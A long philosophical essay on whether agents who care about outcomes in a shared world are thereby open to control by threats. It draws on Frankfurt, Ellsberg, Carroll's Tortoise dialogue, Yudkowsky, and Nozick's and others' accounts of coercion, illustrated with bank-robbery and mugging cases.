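# Does holding values in a shared world make an agent open to control by others?

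## The question and the argument for necessity

People can lose the things they care about, and other people can often cause the loss. In December 1958 a woman in a New York bank pushed a note through a teller's window. She wrote that she had acid in a glass and two men with her, and that unless he gave her what she wanted, she would throw the acid in his face and somebody would get shot. The teller could see a glass of colourless liquid on his ledge and about ninety customers in the room. He gave her $3,420 in a paper bag. The strategic analyst Daniel Ellsberg used the case in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in March 1959, and the mathematician Bill Casselman retells it in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. The woman didn't have to touch the teller, because he cared about his face and, presumably, about the customers. Her threats would have given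 her very little control over a teller who cared about neither.

One can argue that anyone who cares how things turn out in a world that others can also change is in the teller's position. The argument is that somebody can threaten whatever such an agent values, and can therefore control what the agent does. It is a reconstruction that combines ideas from the philosophy of caring, the philosophy of coercion and the theory of bargaining that developed around nuclear strategy in the 1950s. Most of the people who developed these ideas were working on other questions.

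### The terms

A *value* is something an agent cares about for its own sake and is disposed to act on. Passing wishes do not count. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) gives the example of an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. A person may act on it but would not mind if it vanished. Someone who cares about a thing, however, wants to go on wanting it and tries to revive the desire if it fades.

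A *shared world* is one in which more than one agent can affect what happens. An agent in such a world has *exposure* when others can make things worse by the agent's own values. *External control* is another agent's power to determine what this agent does, by any means. A *threat* is a declared intention to cause something the agent disvalues unless the agent meets a demand. *Control by threat* is external control that works because the agent gives in to avoid the threatened harm.

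Control is the hardest of these to define. In an essay on how the parts of a mind steer one another, tsvibt (2022) admits to having no definition of it beyond a set of related words, but observes that making a request of a free person does not steer him, partly because he can refuse. This is why the definition uses the word "settle". A neighbour who asks an agent for a favour, argues with it or annoys it influences the agent, but the agent can still do as it likes.

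Exposure and control can each occur without the other. A farmer whose river runs past a factory is exposed because the factory's owner can poison the water. If his decision to dump waste doesn't depend on what she does, he has no control over when she ploughs, even though she may lose everything. He gains control only when he makes the dumping depend on something she does. Control also doesn't require exposure of this kind, since two strong men can carry a person out of a room without knowing or caring what she values.

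### The argument

1. An agent values how some things in the world turn out.
2. Other agents can affect how those things turn out. So the agent is exposed.
3. The agent's conduct responds to what it expects to happen to those things. So whoever makes the outcome depend on the agent's conduct can choose that conduct.

If all of this holds wherever there are values and other agents, then having values in a shared world makes an agent open to external control.

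The modern source for the first step is an earlier essay, Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*. He begins it, in the text that Cambridge University Press reprinted as a chapter of *The importance of what we care about* (1988), by marking off a third inquiry beside the study of what to believe and the study of how to behave, namely what to care about. Caring, he then argues, is a kind of investment. The person who cares about something identifies himself with it, in the sense that he "makes himself vulnerable to losses and susceptible to benefits" as the thing fares badly or well; Szabat (2014), in *Dlaczego to, o co się troszczymy, jest dla nas ważne*, a Polish commentary on the essay, quotes the passage. In the later lectures Frankfurt makes the point about love, which he treats as one mode of caring. "Loving is risky", he writes, because the lover ties himself to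 the fortunes of something else. He adds that nobody can stop loving merely by deciding to, so the risk is not one that a person can cancel at will when it becomes inconvenient. (Whether people can train themselves out of it is the Stoics' question.)

Frankfurt's claim is about loss, which can come from hail or disease as well as from a blackmailer. He does not say that caring about something puts a person under anyone's control. The second step brings in other agents, and it is hardly controversial for most of what people value, since others can affect their children, houses, reputations and bodies.

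The argument depends most on its third step, whose first half seems to follow from what a value is. If an agent expected its child to come to harm, could prevent it, and felt no pull at all to do so, no one would say that it valued the child's safety. Frankfurt holds that insofar as a person loves something, he necessarily counts its interests as reasons to serve them, and need not look for a further reason. The argument seems inevitable because the disposition that makes something a value at all is the same one that a threatener uses, so an agent apparently could not keep the value and lose the disposition.

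The second half of the step makes a stronger claim, moving from "responds to" to "can choose". A reason may be real and still lose to other reasons, and Frankfurt himself describes the reasons of love as only "often" decisive. There is also a limit to what a threatener can get. The teller gave up the bank's money, but the same glass of acid might not have been enough if the woman had told him to shoot a colleague.

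### What the threatener needs

Step 3 relies on three premises that the short version leaves out: the other agent must know or guess what the agent values, it must be able to tell the agent what it wants, and the agent must believe the other agent. The economist Thomas Schelling states the first two for military violence in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. He writes that to exploit a power to hurt, one has to know what an adversary treasures and what frightens him, and the adversary has to understand which behaviour will bring on the violence and which will prevent it.

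It is often easy to learn what someone values. The woman in the bank needed no research to conclude that a stranger would rather keep his face, because some values are close to universal. Frankfurt lists several that people cannot help having, among them staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and keeping some contact with other human beings. More particular attachments are harder to discover, although they tend to show. Szabat reads Frankfurt as holding that a person reveals her interests and weaknesses by caring. In the sentence she quotes, Frankfurt does not go quite that far, but he does observe that a person who cares about something directs his behaviour by it, and others can watch that behaviour.

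Communication matters because of the form a threat takes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* it has the structure "P will bring about consequences C if and only if Q does A", where A is whatever P wants Q not to do. The "only if" is easy to overlook. It amounts to a promise that the harm will stay away if Q behaves, and without it Q has no reason to behave. (An ordinary commercial offer has the same structure, and how to tell the two apart is a matter for theories of coercion.)

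The premise that gives threateners the most trouble is that the victim believes the threat. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim may well doubt that he will do it. Ellsberg thought this implausibility was built into threats and described four ways around it: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for him, or appear to be irrational. The victim's belief also doesn't have to be true. The teller faced the same choice whether the glass held acid or water, so an agent can come under control through an exposure that exists only in its own estimate of the situation.

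### When giving in looks better

How strong does a threat have to be? *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of threats and how to prevent them, gives an example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

If Bob pays, he loses $1,000 for certain. If he refuses, he loses $10,000 with whatever probability he gives to her pressing the button. Suppose he puts that at 30 per cent. Refusal then costs him 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000 on average, and paying looks better. At 5 per cent the average cost of refusal is $500, and he does better to refuse. The general rule is the *compliance condition*:

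p × h > c

Here *p* is the agent's own estimate of the chance that refusal brings the harm, *h* is the size of the harm, and *c* is the loss from complying. Giving in looks better when the left side is larger. The two sides are equal when p = c/h, a probability Ellsberg called the critical risk. For Bob it is one in ten. For the bank teller, Casselman supposes a scale that assigns a loss of 0 to successful defiance, 20 to handing over the money, and 100 to defiance followed by punishment, so the teller should comply if he thinks the chance of punishment is above one in five. Casselman grants that nobody could really measure such numbers, but a frightened person can make the comparison roughly.

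Both *h* and *c* are measured by the victim's own values. An agent that cares more about the thing under threat will comply at a smaller chance of harm. If Bob had twice as much to lose, the tipping point would fall from one in ten to one in twenty. Caring more about what the threatener demands makes an agent harder to coerce, so a teller devoted to the bank's money would have been a worse target. If complying would be at least as bad for the agent as the harm itself, no probability of harm is high enough to make it comply.

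This form of the condition assumes that complying prevents the harm. Bob may doubt that, since Alice still has her button after he pays. Suppose he thinks she is 30 per cent likely to press it if he refuses and 25 per cent likely to press it if he pays. Paying now costs him $1,000 plus a quarter of his remaining $9,000, or $3,250 on average, against $3,000 for refusing, so he should refuse. Bob is in more danger than before, but Alice can no longer control him, because the harm depends too little on what he does.

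The rule also assumes that the agent considers each demand separately as it arrives and gives whichever answer has the lower expected loss. Some dispute that a rational agent must decide this way, especially those who would commit in advance to a policy of refusing.

### What "necessary" could mean

The claim that agents with values are open to control can be read strongly, as true of every possible agent. A coherent description of one agent that has values but isn't open to control would refute this reading, even if no such agent ever exists. The agent could be all-powerful, or alone in its world with nobody to threaten it. Such cases are easy to construct, but they don't show whether a bank teller is open to control.

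A narrower claim covers only agents that act in a shared world, so solitary and omnipotent beings are not counterexamples to it. A counterexample must live among others who can change things, hold values and act on them, and still be such that nobody can determine what it does by threatening what it values. This might be possible because its values concern only things that others cannot affect, or because others can affect those things but gain nothing by doing so. Having unusual values is not enough. Frankfurt sees "no logical barrier" to a person's loving death or isolation for its own sake, although he thinks the rest of us could make no sense of such a life. Ordinary threats would not work on a person who loved death, but somebody could still threaten to keep him alive.

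Being calm would not be enough to protect the agent from control either. In *Care and vulnerability*, the philosopher Todd May (2024) says that caring about something involves both its importance to the person and a sense of loss when it is threatened, and he asks whether the first could occur without the second. If it could, an agent that never grieved might still comply with demands in order to keep its child safe. It would meet the compliance condition as well as anyone, since the condition concerns what the agent does to avoid harm, not how it feels.

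The most modest reading covers only beings like us, with human bodies and attachments. A counterexample to it must be a life that a human being could lead, so a merely conceivable mind is not enough. If the claim holds only on this reading, it is *contingent*, meaning that it depends on what we happen to value, how we reason or how much power others have over us, and would fail if those were different. Frankfurt's list of things people cannot help caring about belongs here, because he thinks that human nature fixes these concerns but that lacking them involves no contradiction.

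A human counterexample would refute all three readings, because humans are possible agents and act in a shared world. A solitary god refutes only the first, and a single act of defiance refutes none of them. If the teller had told the woman to go away, that would have shown only that he estimated p × h to be less than c that afternoon. A bigger glass or a better-known face among the ninety customers might have changed the result.

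## A tortoise who will not accept a conclusion

The argument for necessity assumes an agent who goes from thinking "this would keep my child safe" to doing it. Most people take that step without noticing, but it is hard to say what makes a mind take it, or even take the simpler step from two premises to the conclusion that follows from them. Arguments don't seem able to make a mind take either step, because a further argument only adds more premises. If every thinking agent needs something other than argument to take these steps, other people may be able to manipulate it, and an agent could be open to control simply because it thinks.

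The difficulty goes back to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue that Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1895. A puzzle he had published a year earlier drew immediate replies from serious logicians, but the dialogue drew none in his lifetime, according to an introduction of the same title by Abeles and Moktefi (2017). Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

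### Five premises and no conclusion

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles catch up with the Tortoise and sit down on his back. The Tortoise offers him a race-course that most people expect to finish in two or three steps, although it really consists of infinitely many stretches, each longer than the one before. (In Zeno's ancient paradox about the same two runners, the stretches get shorter.) The course is a fragment of the first proposition in Euclid's geometry, which Achilles writes in his notebook:

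- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles assumes that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to imagine a reader who accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z follows from them. Achilles thinks such a reader had better take up football. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat him as that reader and force him, by logic, to accept Z.

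Achilles asks him to grant the missing link:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Once Achilles has written C down, the Tortoise accepts it along with A and B, but he asks why he must accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is a new conditional, and that somebody could accept the other three without seeing that this one is true. So Achilles writes it down as D, the Tortoise grants it, and Achilles believes he has won. If the Tortoise still refused to accept Z, he says, "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it." The Tortoise answers that anything Logic is good enough to tell him should be written down, and he has Achilles add E to the notebook: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

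The narrator has business at the bank and leaves them there. When he passes again some months later, Achilles is still on the Tortoise's back, still writing. He has entered a thousand and one steps, and by the Tortoise's count several million remain. The Tortoise has granted everything Achilles asked him to, except Z.

### Rules and premises

The usual diagnosis is that Achilles went wrong when he wrote down C as a premise. A rule of inference is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion. The rule here, *modus ponens*, allows anyone who accepts P and "if P then Q" to conclude Q. Writing the rule into the list adds another premise, but someone still has to draw the conclusion from the list.

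Carroll seems to have held a version of this himself. Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, quotes his explanation to the editor of *Mind* that the truth of a conditional's first part, the truth of its second part and the validity of the step between them are "three distinct propositions". But if the validity is a proposition, the Tortoise can add it as another premise, so Carroll may not have seen the matter quite as his readers do now. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction more sharply. He held that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, and that no number of true statements amounts to that, just as a person can memorise every fact about swimming and still be unable to swim.

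This explains why Achilles keeps filling the notebook without getting what he wants, but it doesn't fully explain why the Tortoise won't accept Z. Engel separates three questions about the Tortoise, which are whether A and B imply Z, whether someone with good reasons for A and B can reasonably believe Z, and what is supposed to move anyone to believe it. The Tortoise could accept that Z follows and that it would be reasonable to believe it, and still not believe it. On one reading Engel considers, he is like a weak-willed person who sees what he ought to do but doesn't do it.

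Max Black, another philosopher whom Engel quotes, thought it made no sense to describe someone as understanding and accepting P and "if P then Q" but not accepting Q. On his view, the Tortoise either doesn't understand the word "if" or is only pretending to accept the premises. This view is attractive for a case this simple, although people do miss consequences of their beliefs when the chain of reasoning is longer. If Black is right, accepting a conditional includes being ready to use it, much as valuing something includes being disposed to act for it.

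### The man on the windowsill

A person can stall in the same way between wanting something and doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who has an end and believes that a certain means is necessary to it, but doesn't intend the means because he doesn't apply instrumental rationality (taking the means to one's ends) to his ends. A friend might urge him to adopt the further end of doing whatever instrumental rationality requires. He may well agree, but he then has two ends and does nothing about either.

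The same entry gives an example from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill and sings cheerfully until the fire reaches him. He has made no mistake about the facts, and people in the street could tell him nothing useful that he doesn't already believe.

Simon Blackburn illustrated this problem with another Tortoise in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995), an essay for the centenary of Carroll's dialogue. As Engel reports it, this Tortoise prefers lettuce to souvlaki and agrees that it is time to choose. Achilles can add that it is right, good or rational to prefer lettuce, and the Tortoise can accept each claim and still not choose. Blackburn concludes, in the spirit of David Hume, that for deliberation to end in a choice, something "not under the control of fact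 and reason" has to be present as a "brute extra". *O desafio da tartaruga humeana*, a Brazilian commentary, finds this more radical than the position of Hume's modern followers, who challenge others to show that any reasons bind people regardless of what they want. On its reading of Blackburn's Tortoise, even the reasons that depend on what people want don't move them, and only passions do.

Blackburn claims only that reason doesn't control the extra thing that finally decides what a person does. It doesn't follow that other people control it. His phrase still raises a worry about control, because someone who can reach that extra thing by other means, for instance by frightening her, might decide for her.

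Others accept the regress without concluding that passions alone move us to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier and Peter Railton both think the regress shows that instrumental rationality has a special standing. Dreier observes that one can't give a reason for acting to someone who never draws practical inferences, so a readiness to draw them is a condition for responding to reasons at all. Railton argues that a sceptic who asks why he should be practically rational is already wondering whether rationality would serve his ends, and can't treat that concern as one more end that he might drop, "on pain of regress". But the sceptic could grant that he has a capacity for matching means to ends and still ask why he should use it.

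Brunero (2005), who also co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, rejects both arguments and offers a more modest one. On his account, instrumental rationality is a higher-order commitment to combine one's ends with the means they require, so it can't be one of the things it combines, just as stirring isn't an ingredient of soup. On this view, the regress doesn't support the idea that practical reason is only a matter of finding means.

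An agent can meet a commitment of this sort by taking the means or by giving up the end. The man on the windowsill could climb out, or he could stop intending to live. Some philosophers read the requirement more strictly, as a demand to take the means for as long as one has the end. The original Tortoise has a similar choice, since a reader who had measured the triangle and found one side longer should doubt A or B before accepting Z. Passing intentions are easy to give up, as when someone learns what a concert costs and stays at home. People mostly can't do the same with what they love, if Frankfurt is right that nobody stops loving by deciding to. This is presumably why people who make threats target what their victims love, such as their children.

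An agent that became a practical tortoise, never taking the means to any end, could perhaps protect itself, because threats would not move it. Christine Korsgaard, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that a person who always lets timidity, idleness or depression derail her never really wills an end and, considered as an agent, does not exist. If a value is something an agent is disposed to act on, such a tortoise has no values either, so it is not an example of an agent that holds them safely. Korsgaard's critics reply that a single lapse does not have these consequences. An agent may nearly always act on its values but occasionally fail to. Broome's man, for example, may have been a sensible traveller until that evening.

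### A mind already in motion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, takes up Carroll's dialogue in *Created Already in Motion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He says that a physical mind needs a *dynamic* to reach Z, his term for something that happens in the mind, as opposed to data the mind stores. For modus ponens, the dynamic is to add Y to the mind's beliefs whenever they include X and "if X, then Y". A rock has no such dynamic, so it would never reach Z however many premises one recited to it.

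Yudkowsky extends the point to action with an invented word. Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off train tracks is *fuzzle*, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. The mind won't act unless it also sends whatever it believes is fuzzle to the part of it that acts. Adding the belief that sending fuzzle actions to that part is itself fuzzle won't help, for the reason Achilles discovered. Even a proof that minds that send fuzzle actions there are more fuzzle than minds that don't won't change a mind, unless it already rewrites itself in whatever way it believes is more fuzzle. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind "must be created already in motion".

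Beverley, in *trust logic not tortoises*, reports a related argument by Romina Padro, who drew on coursework and discussions with the philosopher Saul Kripke. Padro argues that, under certain conditions, nobody who lacks a basic rule of logic can adopt it. Suppose someone has never drawn a conclusion about a particular case from a general statement. Telling him that all inferences of this kind are allowed would not help, because he would have to make such an inference to conclude that any particular one is allowed.

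It is hard to see how any mind could reach a conclusion without taking some steps it has not first justified. This applies to the most cautious reasoner as much as to the most gullible.

### Trying force

Achilles says that Logic would take the Tortoise by the throat and force it to accept the conclusion. Logic can't physically force anyone. Achilles could have tried to, since he sits on the Tortoise throughout the conversation.

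Philosophers had already spent two thousand years on someone more stubborn than the tortoise, the person who denies the principle of non-contradiction. This is the principle that the same thing cannot both have and lack a property at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* explains that Aristotle, in Book IV of his *Metaphysics*, thinks nobody can prove the principle to such a person. A proof would need a firmer premise, and there isn't one, and demanding proof of everything leads to an infinite regress. So Aristotle asks the denier to say something with a definite meaning, such as "human being". If the denier means that and not its opposite, he has relied on the principle himself. If he refuses to speak, Aristotle considers him no better than a plant.

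Aristotle also looks at what the denier does. When the denier thinks he ought to walk to Megara, he walks there. He doesn't walk into a well or over a precipice, so he evidently thinks it better not to fall in, whatever he says about contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the doubt that someone might act as if he believed a thing without believing it. It also suggests that Aristotle could reply that a creature with no beliefs, only movements that happen to keep it out of wells, would be a robot.

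The well works on the denier only because he would rather not fall into it, and other people can exploit that preference. Aristotle remarks that some opponents need persuasion and others need force, although by force he meant refutation in words. Avicenna, the Persian philosopher who died in 1037, recommended physical force. In the metaphysical part of *The Healing*, he proposes putting the obstinate denier into a fire, since fire and the absence of fire are the same to him, beating him, since pain and the absence of pain are the same to him, and denying him food and drink on similar grounds. John Duns Scotus, writing around 1300, repeated the remark in a version that has the treatment continue until the denier concedes that being burned and not being burned are different.

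Avicenna's remark has some merit as an argument. The denier's flinch, like his detour around the well, is evidence that he treats the fire and its absence as different things. But anyone who has watched him avoid wells already knows that, so the fire hurts him without adding to the evidence.

Fire also works only on an opponent who has a body, cares what happens to it, and is moved to act by that care. A rock would lie in the fire, a mind without a body would have nothing to burn, and a denier who felt pain but didn't mind it would carry on denying. Broome's man feels the heat and wants to live, but he sings instead of moving away. An opponent's opinion about contradictions makes no difference to whether fire moves him.

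In Scotus's version the tormentor wants a concession, so this version is much more like extortion. The denier loses very little by speaking and the harm is enormous, so by the compliance condition almost any chance that refusal will prolong the burning is enough to make him say "I concede". His saying it proves nothing, because the same fire would have made him affirm a contradiction if the tormentor had preferred one. He also can't come to believe Z merely because believing it would stop the pain. Prolonged cruelty may change what people believe, as interrogators have sometimes found, but it causes the belief without giving any ground for it.

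In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick observed that philosophers often judge arguments in terms taken from fighting, calling good ones powerful or knockdown and saying that poor ones lack punch. Perhaps, he joked, they need an argument that sets up such reverberations in the brain that anyone who refuses its conclusion dies. He added that the listener could still choose defiance, as he could if a robber demanded his money or his life, whereas a perfect argument would leave him no choice.

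The deadly argument is a threat. It penalizes disbelief but doesn't change the listener's reasoning, so a Tortoise killed by it would die without having accepted Z. Nozick's perfect argument would need no penalty, because it would produce the belief whether or not the listener wanted it. That would also be external control, and an agent that cared about nothing could be subject to it. But if Yudkowsky and Blackburn are right, no argument can work on every listener, because every argument depends on a listener who is already disposed to respond to it.

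### Triggers

Yudkowsky's invented word also shows why someone might infer vulnerability from the regress. A mind with the fuzzle dynamic does whatever it believes to be fuzzle. Since it must at some point act without asking for further justification, anyone who can convince it that an action is fuzzle can get it to take that action. Suppose a hotel's night clerk rings a guest and tells him the building is on fire. He wants to live, so he concludes that he should leave, and he goes out to the street. If the clerk was lying, she has used his good sense to empty his room, a trick that would have been much harder to play on Broome's man.

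But the inference also depends on the premise that others can trigger whatever an agent does automatically, which, as stated, is false. Suppose a monk automatically rings a bell at first light, without deliberating. The villagers can't make the sun rise early. They could hold a lamp outside his window, but how much control that gives them over the bell depends on how well they can imitate a sunrise and how closely he looks.

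The monk could look more closely. But any check he makes is another step he takes without further permission, and a villager who knows how he checks can try to satisfy it. If he adds a second check on the first, and a third on the second, he begins to resemble Achilles with his notebook. So he can never be certain that nobody will fool him, but he only needs a check that the villagers lack the means to cheat.

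Suppose now that the clerk was telling the truth. Her call still sent the guest into the street, and he still responded automatically, but it would be odd to say that she controlled him. She could not have kept him in bed by telling the truth, and he would have done the same if he had smelled smoke or heard the news from a child. Similarly, a person using a pocket calculator chooses the sum but not the answer, and Achilles can't use Euclid's premises to convince the Tortoise that the sides are unequal. An honest speaker still has some power because she chooses which truths to mention. A skilful advocate can greatly influence a jury with true statements alone, though hearing the other side helps protect the jury.

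An agent can therefore respond to good reasons without being controlled by whoever states them, but responding to good reasons does not reliably protect it from control. The bank teller also had a good reason to act. If the woman meant what she wrote, he had to hand over the money to keep his face, and his inference was as sound as the guest's. Unlike the honest clerk, she had created the reason herself to get him to do what she wanted. An arsonist who will burn the hotel unless the guest pays also gives him a reason as real as the clerk's, and may control him with it.

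Carroll's regress supports the argument for necessity at only one point, by giving grounds for thinking that an agent who acts on its values must have some automatic step from caring to acting. Other people's power to choose what the agent does must come instead from what they can do to the world or make the agent believe about it. Nobody could threaten a mind that cared about nothing and only drew inferences, even though it would need automatic steps as much as any other mind.

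The regress also leaves open which steps an agent takes. Engel mentions, as a far-fetched reading of the Tortoise, a deviant rule that allows the usual inference except in geometry. A practical tortoise could have a similar rule, on which he takes the means to his ends unless somebody has made them the means in order to get him to take them. He would run from a fire but would not pay an arsonist. The rule may be foolish, and he might lose a hotel by following it, but he would be taking steps without permission, as everyone does, and Carroll's dialogue does not rule him out.

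## A gunman who demands money

A man with a gun stops a woman on an empty street and says, "Your money or your life." She has $200 in her purse. He knows nothing about her, but he can safely assume she would rather lose the money than die.

Suppose that dying would be as bad for her as losing $5 million (an arbitrary figure), and that she thinks there is a 1% chance he will shoot if she refuses. Refusing then carries an expected loss equivalent to $50,000, while paying costs her $200, so she easily meets the compliance condition. The gunman has made her survival depend on what she does with her purse, and she pays because she wants to survive. He hasn't touched her or changed what she wants.

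Doubting him would give her a reason to refuse only if she doubted him almost completely. Paying and refusing are equally good when her chance of dying if she refuses is $200 divided by $5 million, or one in 25,000. If she were 99 per cent sure that the gun was a toy, and thought that a man with a real one would fire one time in a hundred, that chance would be one in 10,000, so she should still pay.

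A victim who doesn't mind dying is harder to rob this way. At the original odds, anyone who thought death no worse than losing $20,000 would have no reason to pay, and someone who didn't mind death at all would keep the purse even if she were certain the gunman would fire. But someone who is ready to die may still be terrified of spending twenty years unable to walk, and a gunman who realizes this can threaten that instead. A victim would be safe from threats only if she were indifferent to everything the gunman could do to her.

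The gunman can also ask for too much. She would pay up to $50,000, if she had it, to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of being killed. If he told her to shoot her brother, and she cared more about her brother than about her own life, no threat to her life would make her do it.

### Nozick's conditions

Earlier philosophers wrote a good deal about when rulers may coerce people and rather little about what coercion is. Robert Nozick tried to define it in an essay called "Coercion" (1969), which has influenced nearly all later accounts. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the gunman coerces the woman into giving up her purse if and only if all of these are true:

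1. He wants to stop her from keeping the purse.
2. He tells her something.
3. What he tells her means that if she keeps it, he will do something that makes keeping it worse for her than giving it up.
4. She finds this believable.
5. She gives up the purse.
6. She does so partly to make it less likely that he will do what he said.

Whether he coerces her depends on her values in two ways. The harm has to be something she would mind, and minding it has to be part of her reason for giving in. If she gave him the purse only because he looked hungry, he would not have coerced her, even if he had threatened her with the gun.

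Nozick's conditions cover only threats that work. If the victim tells the gunman to get lost and he runs away, he has tried to coerce her and failed. Most later writers accept this, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the difference between coercion and a failed attempt may depend only on the victim's mood. Nozick also leaves out the thief who wrenches the purse from her hand, because that thief doesn't influence any choice she makes.

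### Threats and offers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a company that makes a life-saving drug could also say "Your money or your life". The patient might be very glad to hear it, so something other than the words must distinguish the gunman's threat from the company's offer.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with a *baseline*, meaning how things would normally go for her. The worse half of the gunman's proposal is that he shoots her if she keeps her purse. Normally she could keep her purse without being shot, so he proposes to make her worse off than the baseline, and his proposal is a threat. If a travel agent will provide a holiday only if the customer pays, the worse half of the proposal is that she gets no holiday. She had no holiday before, so this would not make her worse off,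 and the proposal is an offer.

It isn't always clear what is normal. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and people may expect something because they predict it or because they have a right to it. He gives the case of a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day says he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him, and it would be strange to deny that he acts under coercion.

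The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes Nozick's other case, in which a drug dealer tells a regular customer, an addict, that he will stop selling to him unless the addict assaults someone. The addict expects the dealer to keep supplying him, but the dealer does not owe him drugs. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the baseline without beatings and the addict prefers the one with drugs, so both proposals count as threats.

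This distinction probably has little to do with whether caring makes someone controllable. Michael Garnett, in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018), compares two pharmacists, each with a customer who urgently needs a medicine. One runs a private business and charges a fair price of $50. The other receives public money to dispense the medicine free but demands a $50 kickback. Only the corrupt pharmacist wrongs his customer, who could justifiably ask for his money back. But each customer loses $50 if he pays and goes without the medicine if he doesn't, so their need gives them the same reason to pay.

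A person who cares about things is therefore open to offers as well as threats. Offers usually leave her freer than threats do, because she can ignore a travel agent and be no worse off than before, but the woman with the purse can't return to her earlier situation by ignoring the gunman.

Garnett also describes a case in which nobody violates anyone's rights. A man is so in love that he can't imagine a worthwhile life without his partner. She doesn't feel the same, his religious practices irritate her, and she tells him she will leave unless he cuts his ties with his religious community. He pleads, then gives in. She was entitled to leave, so on accounts that define coercion by rights, she has not coerced him. Garnett thinks coercion can be bad for a person even when it wrongs nobody, because it subjects his will to someone else's. If he is right, the lover is controlled in much the same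 way as the woman with the purse, and only because he loves his partner so much.

### A desire she would rather not have

Harry Frankfurt set a stricter condition for coercion than Nozick did. In "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973), he wanted coercion to explain why we excuse people for what they do under threat, and he thought a threat could excuse them only if it overwhelmed them. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that a coercive threat makes the victim want to escape the harm so badly that he will do as he is told, even if he doesn't want to obey and thinks it unreasonable.

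Brixel (2023), in *Freedom, Desire, and Necessity*, explains that on this account the victim also wishes the desire did not move her. Someone who gives up a secret under torture may wish she had the strength to die without revealing it. Frankfurt calls this an "inner defeat".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt says earlier in the same essay that coercive threats require a victim who depends on the threatener to meet his needs, and a threatener who exploits this. The drug dealer's addicted customer certainly depends on the dealer. Suppose he also hates his craving and would be glad to wake up without it. He doesn't care about the drug for its own sake, so it is not one of his values, yet the dealer can use the craving to make him hurt a stranger. Perhaps he values relief from withdrawal. But if a craving can move someone who values neither its object nor the relief,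 then to escape control by threat, one would have to get rid of unwanted desires as well as values.

Frankfurt's account fits the torture victim and the addict better than the woman with the purse. She may calmly decide that $200 is a low price for her life, and approve of her wish to stay alive. Brixel describes another mugging victim, who is so proud and rebellious that she is capable of choosing to die. If she hands over her money anyway, the mugger has forced her to, even though she could have resisted her desire to live.

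Brixel thinks that people usually resent coercion because it makes them act unfreely, so resenting the position the mugger has put them in can't be what makes these victims unfree. He imagines a Stoic slave who calmly holds his master's chamber pot to avoid a thrashing, because he believes that one should not rail against what one can't control. The slave is plainly unfree even though he resents nothing.

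Brixel's own explanation develops an idea from Aristotle and Marx, that a person does something freely only if she does it at least partly for its own sake. The woman hands over her purse only to stay alive. If she had wanted to hand it over anyway, the gunman would not have needed to threaten her. He forces her in the sense that she has to do something she doesn't want for its own sake to keep her life, which she does want for its own sake.

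On this account, the gunman can force his victim to act because she cares about what he threatens, and Brixel holds that people act less freely the more they have at stake. A threat to kill her usually makes her action less free than a threat to destroy her stamp collection would. But a person can act freely only because she wants some things for their own sake. If she stopped caring about anything so that no gunman could threaten her, she would have nothing left to do for its own sake and would never act freely again.

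Brixel's account covers much more than control by other people. On his account, a sailor who throws his cargo overboard to save his ship from a storm acts unfreely in the same way as the woman, and so does someone who scrubs a toilet only because she wants a clean one. Neither needs to be under anyone's control. Brixel leaves open what is special about being subject to another person, so his account explains why the woman is unfree but not why she is under the gunman's control.

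### The gun

The gunman controls the woman because he has the gun. Her caring about her life isn't enough to explain his control, since he presumably wants to live too and she can't give him orders.

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) complains that philosophers since Nozick have paid almost no attention to how one person gains the power to threaten another. He calls this the "pressure" approach, because it treats coercion as pressure on the victim's will. He prefers an older "enforcement" approach, which defines coercion as the use of superior power to determine what someone else does or, more often, doesn't do. Threats are one way to use this power, but the powerful can also tie people up, lock them in or disable them. Anderson quotes J. R. Lucas, who wrote in 1966 that imprisonment was the paradigm of coercion, since it works however stubborn the prisoner is.

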